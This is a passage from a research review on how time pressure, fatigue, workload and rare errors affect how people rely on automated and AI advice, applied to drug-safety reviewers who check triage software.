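Laboratory experiments can measure how people treat wrong advice when they have less time, which the queueing models had to assume. In most of these experiments, researchers ask volunteers to judge a series of items, show them a computer's advice on each one, make some of the advice wrong and vary the time allowed. They record overreliance as well as reliance, which is how much people follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. More reliance isn't necessarily bad. Someone in a hurry may do better by following accurate advice than by ignoring it, and some of the earliest experiments found this.

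### Automated aids before modern AI

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had participants look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid whose reliability varied. Participants with little time depended on the aid more than those who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved the results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. The paper suggests using time pressure to get people to rely on good automation they would otherwise ignore.

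*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes the same effect in earlier work by Rice and Keller. Given enough time, people with a highly reliable aid tended to ignore it and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as it would have alone. In their own experiment, Tunstall and Rice found a smaller benefit when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people who can see the target have less to gain from an aid.

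Experiments with simulated luggage screening were less encouraging. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested 45 novices, who had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for guns and knives in each X-ray image. For half of the images they had an aid that was right 85% of the time, and nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. The aid made no significant difference to this loss, and there was no sign that people relied on it more when hurried. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on bags that contained a weapon and by only 4.0 on bags that didn't. Part of that gap may exist because the experiment counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon".

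Participants in this experiment could see only a small part of each image at a time and moved the visible window with a mouse, so the researchers knew how much they had inspected. On bags without a weapon, both the aid and time pressure made people stop searching earlier. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used the same technique with letters hidden in a simulated medical image and a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people worse at the task when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. They still searched less with the aid and under pressure, and with or without time pressure they did worse than the aid alone. Accuracy can therefore stay steady even when people check less. In drug safety, the equivalent would be a reviewer who stops opening the call notes but whose results look fine because the software is usually right.

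Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite another pair of luggage-screening experiments, by the same two researchers, as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but the main results of those experiments concern accuracy. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray image and worked without an aid, with a highly reliable one, or with a less reliable one. Time pressure reduced accuracy with or without an aid when the advice came before participants inspected the image, but only for those without an aid when it came afterward. Pressure had improved performance for Rice's participants with good aids, but it did not do so in either of these experiments. Hurried people evidently didn't rely on the aid enough to make up for what they missed, but this doesn't show that they relied on it less.

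### Whether the advice comes first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was the best choice, another was acceptable but treated fewer symptoms, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation, with a short reason, alongside the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

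Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle and a separate timer for the whole session. When the 60 seconds ran out, the digits turned red and began to count below zero, but nothing else happened.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed, and accuracy gives half credit for the second-best medicine. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who had worked under a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without them.

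| Condition | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 79% | 76% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence in these experiments that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. Some of the rise may have little to do with trust in the AI, though. Unaided people also did much worse with a timer, and a hurried person could easily choose the second-best medicine without any advice. The paper gives no comparable figure for the unaided group, so it is hard to tell how much of the 18-point rise the advice caused.

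Overall accuracy barely fell in the groups with AI, because the advice was right more often than not. Under the timer, people with this mediocre AI scored more than 20 points higher than people without it. A company that removed the AI in a busy month to protect its reviewers from overreliance could easily end up with more errors.

These averages also give two rough points on the kind of curve that Bartolucci and Vivo's model needs, in which missed errors fall as review time grows. With advice first, people followed 41% of the bad recommendations at 76 seconds per puzzle and 59% at 41 seconds. If we fit an exponential curve through both points and assume that errors fall to zero with unlimited time, κ is about 0.6 per minute and overreliance is about 90% at zero review time. Two points can't test the shape of a curve, and a one-minute puzzle is a poor guide to a ten-minute safety case. But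 the calculation shows that researchers could measure such a curve for safety reviewers without much difficulty.

Swaroop and colleagues also split their participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half, and found that behavior in the first ten minutes predicted behavior in the last ten. The less overreliant half did better than either the AI alone or people without it, even under time pressure, while the other half did no better than the AI alone. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted who would fall into which half, so a company would have to find out by watching how its reviewers handle known errors.

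Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to study an item before giving their own answer and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's. Less time to study the item did not consistently make people follow the AI more, and the effect depended on the task. They usually followed it less when they had less time to reconsider.

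This looks like the opposite of what happened to the alien doctors who saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues point to anchoring, which fits both results. People tend to start from the first answer available and adjust away from it with effort. Time pressure cuts that adjustment short, so a hurried person stays near whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. A safety reviewer who opens a case in which the software has already filled in "non-serious" sees the AI's answer first, and time pressure does more harm in that order.

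### More reliance, but few errors to count

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology professionals: 25 pathologists, two residents and one other staff member. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working detection model whose estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and far off for many of the others.

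Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert whose unaided estimate had been correct switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. Of these cases, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without.

The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Wrong advice must have overturned a higher share of the correct judgments it contradicted. The figure also leaves out false confirmation, in which wrong advice reinforces an expert's own mistake by agreeing with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), by the same research group, examines that problem.

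The equal counts of 19 also do not rule out an effect of time pressure. Treating the 280 estimates in each condition as independent gives a margin of error on the difference of about four percentage points either way. Time pressure could have raised the true rate from 7% to 10% without showing up in this experiment.

Reliance, which the researchers could measure on almost every image, did rise. They calculated it as

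R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. R is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its figure. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Suppose an expert alone estimates 40% tumor cells and the AI says 10%. The final estimate is 25.6% with R at 0.48 and 23.8% with R at 0.54. This difference of less than two points would change nothing in most cases, but here it crosses the 25% line and reverses the decision. Whether a drug reaction is serious is also a yes-or-no decision, so giving the software's answer slightly more weight would matter only in borderline cases.

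Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the errors varied so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in groups of 19. The evidence that reliance rose is stronger. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reported that reliance in the overturned cases alone was also higher with the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58.

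Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had more participants but similarly few errors to study. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photos were of the same person. After each answer, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. Participants reversed their first answer in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials. The system helped most in the 2-second trials, where people's own answers were worst.

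The system made only two mistakes in each block of 26 trials. Its wrong verdicts cut participants' accuracy by 44% in the 2-second trials, 45% in the 5-second trials and 31% in the 10-second trials. The pattern suggests that time pressure increases overreliance, but it was not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues say that an experiment with more system errors would be needed to settle the question. Studies of this kind generally face this problem, because making the AI's accuracy more realistic leaves fewer mistakes to study.

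According to the counts in the paper, participants switched to the system's answer in 16% of all trials when it was right and in 18% when it was wrong. They switched most often when they had been guessing, so their own doubt seems to have driven the decision more than the quality of the advice. They had little else to go on, since the photos had disappeared by the time the system's answer appeared. A safety reviewer can go back to the case file if there is time.

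### Money, explanations and chatbots

A late safety report can bring a warning letter, so reviewers work under a threat as well as a time limit. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared the two kinds of pressure. They had 302 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's opinion. Each judged eight reviews in each of three conditions. In the basic condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In another, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if given within 30 seconds.

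The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but it hardly changed their accuracy. It also made them somewhat more likely to abandon a correct answer when the advice was wrong, unless the AI highlighted the words its verdict was based on. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly found that participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer but tended to follow the AI more when it was wrong. Extra time evidently doesn't protect people from bad advice if they use it to convince themselves that the advice is right.

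The time limit made people faster and less accurate. Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first accepted correct advice, and how often people who were right at first rejected wrong advice. Under time pressure, both rates fell for participants who saw explanations with the advice. These participants had therefore become worse at telling when to follow the AI, rather than just following it more. However, one participant described simply deferring to the AI in the timed trials: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

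The fall was largest among participants who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Without time pressure, these explanations had helped people both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice, but the time limit canceled this benefit. If safety departments have a language model justify its classifications, the justifications may therefore help least when the queue is longest. The task was unusual, however, because people can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on exactly half. Its verdicts were no more accurate than chance, and participants had little knowledge of their own to check them against, whereas a reviewer who knows a drug's label is better placed to judge the AI's advice.

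The experiment closest to reviewing a long safety case is probably the one in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). The 393 participants read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. They had either 10 minutes, which was too little, or 30, which was enough. Some could use a chatbot based on a large language model throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

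With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the work of people who began alone but did little for those who started with the chatbot. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they seem not to have noticed these differences.

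If the same holds for safety reviewers, giving them more time would not by itself restore human review as a check on the AI. A reviewer who starts from the AI's draft might do little better with 30 minutes than with 10. The comparison is limited because Zhi and colleagues scored the quality of the essays, not whether people caught the chatbot's mistakes.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments show fairly consistently that time pressure makes people worse at judging items without advice. Results differ on whether it also makes people accept more wrong advice, and differences in experimental design partly explain why.

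| Experiment | Participants | When the advice appeared | How often it was wrong | Time limit | More wrong advice accepted under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 45 novices | Before the image | 15% | 5 or 10 seconds | No sign of greater dependence |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 online participants | Before or after own answer | 40%, including second-best advice | 60 seconds, not enforced | Yes if before, slightly if after |
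| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | With the image, weeks after own answer | Well off on up to half of the images | 10 seconds | Not more often, but reliance rose |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 online participants | After own answer | 8% | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to view the faces | No significant increase |
| Haduong and Smith | 302 online participants | After own answer | 50% | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | Yes, most clearly with AI-written explanations |

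Much depends on how good the aid is compared with the person. In a yes-or-no task, suppose the aid is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is the one that is right is

q = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

In the face-matching experiment, a was 0.923 and people's unaided accuracy was 0.653, so q is about 0.86. If time pressure leads people to give way in 100 more disagreements, they correct 86 mistakes and make 14 new ones. In the 2021 luggage experiment, a was 0.85 and unaided accuracy was 0.883, so q is about 0.43 and giving way would have done slightly more harm than good. Rieger and colleagues likewise suggest that their participants were sensible not to depend on the aid. They add that Rice's experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice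 but to trust the aid.

Since q grows as h shrinks, some extra reliance on the aid under time pressure is reasonable. A person who is right 90% of the time when unhurried should overrule an aid that is right 85% of the time. If hurrying cuts that person's accuracy to 80%, they should defer to the aid instead. People who rely more on an aid under pressure in an experiment may therefore be responding reasonably to their own reduced accuracy.

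For safety cases, though, q is an incomplete measure, because wrongly labelling a case "non-serious" does far more harm than wrongly labelling one "serious". If the 86 corrected mistakes are trivial rashes that a reviewer would have kept on the fast track, and the 14 new ones include liver injuries sent to the slow track, the accuracy score rises but patients are worse off. The luggage researchers reported missed weapons separately from false alarms, but most of these experiments give every error the same weight.

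Expertise also matters, perhaps more than time pressure. In Rosbach and colleagues' data, each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance on the AI. The countdown raised reliance by the same amount. Going by these averages, a hurried pathologist with more than 15 years' experience would still rely on the AI less than an unhurried one with fewer than five. The researchers caution that experienced people may also ignore good advice. Most of the other experiments used people with no training in the task, so their results probably overstate how far qualified reviewers would follow the software.

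People can rely on automation more by one measure but not by another. In a study by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when time ran short but didn't significantly change how they solved the problem. Similarly, the experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study moved further toward the AI's figure but didn't cross the 25% line more often. A regulator would care most about the wrong decisions that get through, which these experiments measure least precisely.

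### From a countdown to a pile of cases

No one reviews safety cases under a ten-second limit. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on each case is also unrealistic in their own field, because pathologists feel deadlines as a volume of specimens to get through. Safety reviewers under a 15-day deadline are in the same position. On most days no single case is urgent, but there are 60 in the queue and time to review only 42.

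A reviewer with a pile of cases can decide how long to spend on each, which she can't do when every case has a fixed time limit. She can give a liver injury 20 minutes and a rash two. If she chooses well, a 30% cut in her average time may do little damage, because the lost time comes from cases that needed little checking. If she lets the software's label decide which cases to skim, the damage could be worse than in the laboratory, since a serious case marked "non-serious" would get the least attention. Experiments that impose the same limit on every item can't show which of these happens. Swaroop and colleagues came closest, because their participants could overrun the 60 seconds on a hard puzzle and make up the time on an easy one.

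Participants in the experiments also cut their time per case more sharply than a reviewer would in a surge, but for a much shorter period. In the surge described earlier, the reviewer goes from ten minutes per case to seven, a 30% cut, for 30 working days. Participants in the alien-doctor experiment who saw the advice first cut their time by 46%, but only for 20 minutes. The experiments may therefore overstate the effect of hurrying on a single case, and they don't measure how weeks of hurrying affect attention.

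In most of these experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than it should be in a working system. Participants have good reason to stay alert when the AI is wrong on half the items. A safety reviewer whose software is right 95% of the time has less reason to, and might overlook a larger share of its mistakes even without time pressure.

The alien puzzles also made checking unusually easy by putting everything a participant needed on one screen, while the face-matching experiment made it unusually hard by taking the evidence away. Checking a safety case means opening the call notes, the hospital letter and the drug's label, and a hurried reviewer can skip any of them. The luggage and medical-image experiments are a better model for this than the ones that recorded only answers, because they also recorded how much of each picture people looked at. A company could collect similar data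 by logging which documents its reviewers open before they approve a case.

In both experiments, people sped up more than the time limits required, and this finding may carry over to case review better than the error rates. Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds per review without a limit and 20 seconds when the limit was 30. Swaroop and colleagues' participants had 60 seconds per puzzle and used 41 with the advice in front of them. A safety database that displays the days remaining on every case might similarly hurry reviewers who have plenty of time.

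In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked under a timer for five minutes stayed fast in the next block, which had no timer. The experiment covered only minutes, and nobody has tested whether the effect lasts for weeks. If it does, reviewers who learn to approve a case in seven minutes during a surge may keep doing so after the backlog has gone.

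## Studies of fatigue, workload and rare errors

A ten-second countdown affects one decision, but a reviewer with a 15-day deadline works through cases for hours, day after day. Over that time, her attention may fade, and she may stop expecting the software to be wrong. She may have to read faster on busy days, and she may learn to ignore flags if they are constant. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from radiology, where hospitals record how many scans each person reads and often learn later what that person missed.

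### Attention over a long session

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Hundreds of papers discuss it, but when Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues published *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* in 2024, they knew of only four studies that had measured it in real work.

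Their own study covered the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 specialists. It used the time stamp on each decision to count how many women's mammograms a specialist had read since their last break of 20 minutes or more. The rate at which specialists found cancers did not fall significantly over 200 women, which took most of them more than two hours. Over the same stretch, they sped up from 74 seconds per woman to 55 and called back fewer women for further tests (from 4.7% to 3.2%). The drop was mostly among women who did not have cancer. In half of the trial, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end cannot explain it.

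The study doesn't rule out a modest decline in cancer detection. Every five additional cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, the odds fall by about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. An earlier study of 610,104 women in Norway, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found a small decline. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists there found 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms.

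Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute both results to a change in the threshold for action. As a session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call a woman back. A safety reviewer whose threshold rose similarly would overrule the software less often late in the afternoon. She would make fewer needless corrections. She would also miss more real errors, but only if some were hard to see.

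The specialists in England could also choose their own pace and breaks, which may have protected them from a decline in performance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance showed little sign of decline when the workload was low or moderate, but did decline when it was high. A review team with a backlog is closer to the high-workload condition.

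### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Good triage software makes serious cases similarly rare among those it marks "non-serious". In the earlier illustration, one in 100 of those cases was serious.

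Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested in a working clinic whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the single sitting, when half the cases had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

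The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the sitting, the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer from a needless recall, so they may have flagged doubtful images more freely. They raised more false alarms there (27% compared with 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem but see no practical way around it, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

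A second reviewer may not solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. The majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer most people give. A company would do better to send a case back whenever either of two reviewers objects. That catches at least as many errors as one reviewer would, provided neither becomes less careful because of the other, but it produces more false alarms.

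Boredom may partly explain the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on half of the screens for some people and on 10% for others. After a quarter of the screens, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The evidence is correlational and self-reported, but it suggests that fading attention contributes to these misses.

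It is less clear how much the effect depends on feedback. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each item whether they had been right. People apparently learn to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. But the students who sorted blood cells and the people who searched for the T had no such feedback during the main task, and they still missed targets more often when targets were rare. A safety reviewer seldom hears that a case she approved was wrong, and she could easily take the silence as confirmation.

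Software that makes fewer errors is still better overall, despite the low-prevalence effect. Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's errors from 500 to 100 in every 10,000 cases, and reviewers, who now see fewer errors, miss 30% of them instead of 20%. The number of errors that get through falls from 100 to 30. Without the effect, it would have fallen to 20. Reviewers would have to miss every error to cancel the benefit of the upgrade. But a company that relied on the miss rate it measured with the old software would underestimate how many of the new software's errors get through.

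### Volume, speed and long shifts

The most direct test of faster reading is a small pilot experiment with five radiologists. Each read 12 abdominal CT scans at normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60, and four of the five radiologists did worse. If misses follow the exponential curve used earlier, with no minimum miss rate, a 30% cut in reading time would raise the rate of major misses from 10% to about 18%. With so few scans, this is only a rough estimate.

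In ordinary work, errors are also more common when volume is high. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers seven years of brain and spine scans at a US academic hospital. The radiologists' colleagues had found 643 errors through random checks and corrected reports. Radiologists made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, and 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28. In a separate grouping, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 scans. It was lower above 90, but there were few such shifts.

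These differences are probably somewhat exaggerated because Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most sharply. They also did not adjust for shift length, so 30 scans in six hours counted the same as 30 in twelve. However, they suspect that busy shifts contain more simple scans, which would hide part of the effect.

A larger study covered 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. The average shift had 68 examinations, while the average shift with a major error had 119. A shift with more examinations offers more chances to make an error, so the second average would be higher even if the error rate per examination were the same on every shift. It would then equal the mean for all shifts plus the variance divided by that mean, which is about 121 with the study's standard deviation of 60. These averages are therefore no evidence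 that busy radiologists read each scan less accurately.

The same study's result on shift length is harder to dismiss. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that errors in the study occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Errors spread evenly over a 12-hour shift would average six hours in, so either accuracy fell late in the shift or radiologists read more scans then. The review also cites a comparison of day and night work that found little difference for most scans. The rate of major discrepancies rose from 0.13% by day to 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, and from 0.15% to 0.23% for MRI and CT of blood vessels.

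Other hospitals have found no such pattern. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports that senior staff corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. The night staff had fewer reports an hour (20 compared with 26), and the hospital limited shifts to 12 hours and required a full day of rest before a night shift. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London hospital, which found that speed mattered less than other human and technical factors. Everyday records can hide the harm of being rushed, because a radiologist may be fast because she is skilled or because the scans are easy. The pilot experiment avoided this problem by assigning the speed.

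### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to fewer alerts as their number grows, especially when many are false. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts from software that looks for brain bleeds are false in emergency departments where bleeds are uncommon. Unlike a doctor, who might ignore a pop-up warning, a safety reviewer has to open every flagged case, but she can downgrade it after a glance.

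Reviewers are prone to trust the software too little when it flags a case and too much when it doesn't. Frequent false alarms lead them to discount flags, while long runs of correctly unflagged cases lead them to expect that there is nothing to find. If the company makes the software flag more cases so that fewer serious ones are missed, the additional false alarms make reviewers discount flags even more.

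*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer can eventually make the whole system less safe. Such models need a curve for how quickly people tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes this curve and simulates the reviewers, so a company cannot use its results to determine how many flags a day are too many.

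### After a night without sleep

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) found that people relied less on an automated aid when they were exhausted. They had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. When something broke, the aid named the fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against the system's readings before ordering a repair. Near the end of the second session, after dozens of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

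Seven of the 16 students who encountered this error during the day followed the wrong advice, compared with only one of the 16 who encountered it at night. The groups are small, but a gap this large would seldom arise by chance. Checking rates over the whole session support this result, since students checked 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis at night and 92% during the day. The seven who followed the wrong advice during the day had checked only 62% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the nine who caught the error had checked them all.

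Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the tired students knew they were at risk of making mistakes and compensated by being careful. But the students found the work more demanding at night and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble when they had to go back to working without it.

The extra care also meant that the students took 16% longer on each diagnosis at night (22.7 seconds) than by day (19.6 seconds). They had time for this because they had few faults to deal with, and the paper notes that the result may apply only when the overall workload is fairly low. A reviewer in a surge has no time to compensate this way. One sleepless night also differs from a month of too little sleep, during which people may stop noticing how tired they are.

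### Months of checking AI output

Recent research on people who check AI output at work relies mostly on their own accounts. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, their interest and the time available. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the result. Some realized only later that they had been checking less, so asking reviewers whether they still check carefully may not reveal much.

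The consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported that 14% of those who used AI had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it too much. Fortune (2026) reported that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue. UNLEASH (2026), a human-resources news site, reported that those with AI-related fatigue made 39% more major errors. These results are self-reported and cannot show whether overseeing AI caused the errors, because people in badly run jobs might report more oversight, fatigue and errors.

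Experiments on oversight tend to be short. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), teachers and other experts checked an AI's test grading only briefly, and the paper calls for studies that follow people who do such work regularly.

There is little direct evidence about drug-safety staff. A search of an open-access collection of biomedical papers for pharmacovigilance workload, burnout and turnover found one survey of company employees. The search did not cover device-complaint staff or error rates by caseload. *Current career situations of Chinese pharmacovigilance professionals working for pharmaceutical companies* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 127 people in China in the spring of 2020. More than two thirds worked at least 40 hours a week, though only 6% worked more than 60. About 40% slept five hours or less a night, and 84% had thought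 about leaving their employer.

In the survey by Tang and colleagues, 71% of respondents had worked in the field for three years or less. Respondents passed the survey on to colleagues, so they may not be typical, and the survey did not measure errors. But among the pathology staff tested under a countdown, less experienced people relied more on the AI, so high turnover could weaken the human check even if nobody is tired. In interviews for *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Pharmacovigilance Systems in Three Arab Countries*, staff at Jordan's national drug-safety center said that they entered reports irregularly for lack of time and that colleagues they had trained moved to other departments.

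### What a deadline adds

The low-prevalence effect occurs even without a deadline. The radiologists who missed 30% of the planted cancers had no legal deadline, and *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that readers speed up by 9% to 23% during a session even in laboratory studies. Giving companies 30 days instead of 15 would not make the software's errors more common or the work less monotonous. A deadline may still worsen the effect by making people hurry, since Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that forcing people to wait before answering reduces it. In a surge, however, a new kind of injury may cause the software to make errors more often, which would weaken the effect.

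Overtime is a more direct result of the deadline. To avoid hurrying during the surge, the illustrative reviewer would have to review cases for ten hours a day, on top of any other duties. She would regularly reach the hours in which the remote radiologists' errors peaked. She would also lose the freedom to take a break when she needed one, a freedom that may have protected the mammogram readers in England.

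A deadline could also do harm by making the work uneven. If reviewers put cases off until they are nearly due, some days become much busier than others, even when the total number of cases is manageable. Ivanovic and colleagues found 1.59 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with up to 24 scans and 2.44 on shifts with 25 to 66. If volume caused that difference, reading 48 scans in one shift would produce about one and a half times as many errors as splitting them evenly over two.

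## Natural experiments: decisions made close to a deadline

Drug regulators let decisions pile up until they are nearly due, and researchers have tracked what later happened to the drugs approved at the last moment. Similar records exist for patent offices and hospital emergency departments. None of these decisions involved AI, so the studies show how limited time affects human judgment, but not how far hurried people trust software. However, the officials and doctors were making real decisions, and some of the consequences took years to appear.

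In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than a researcher determine who faces a deadline. The main difficulty is that hard cases take longer, so the cases that officials decide just before a deadline may differ from the rest.

### Drug approvals just before the review deadline

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer something existing treatments do not. For other drugs, it was 12 months until 1997, when it became 10 months. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but the agency promises to meet them for 90% of new drugs. Missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

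In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a drug was later withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the first group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). These drugs were also more likely to receive a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

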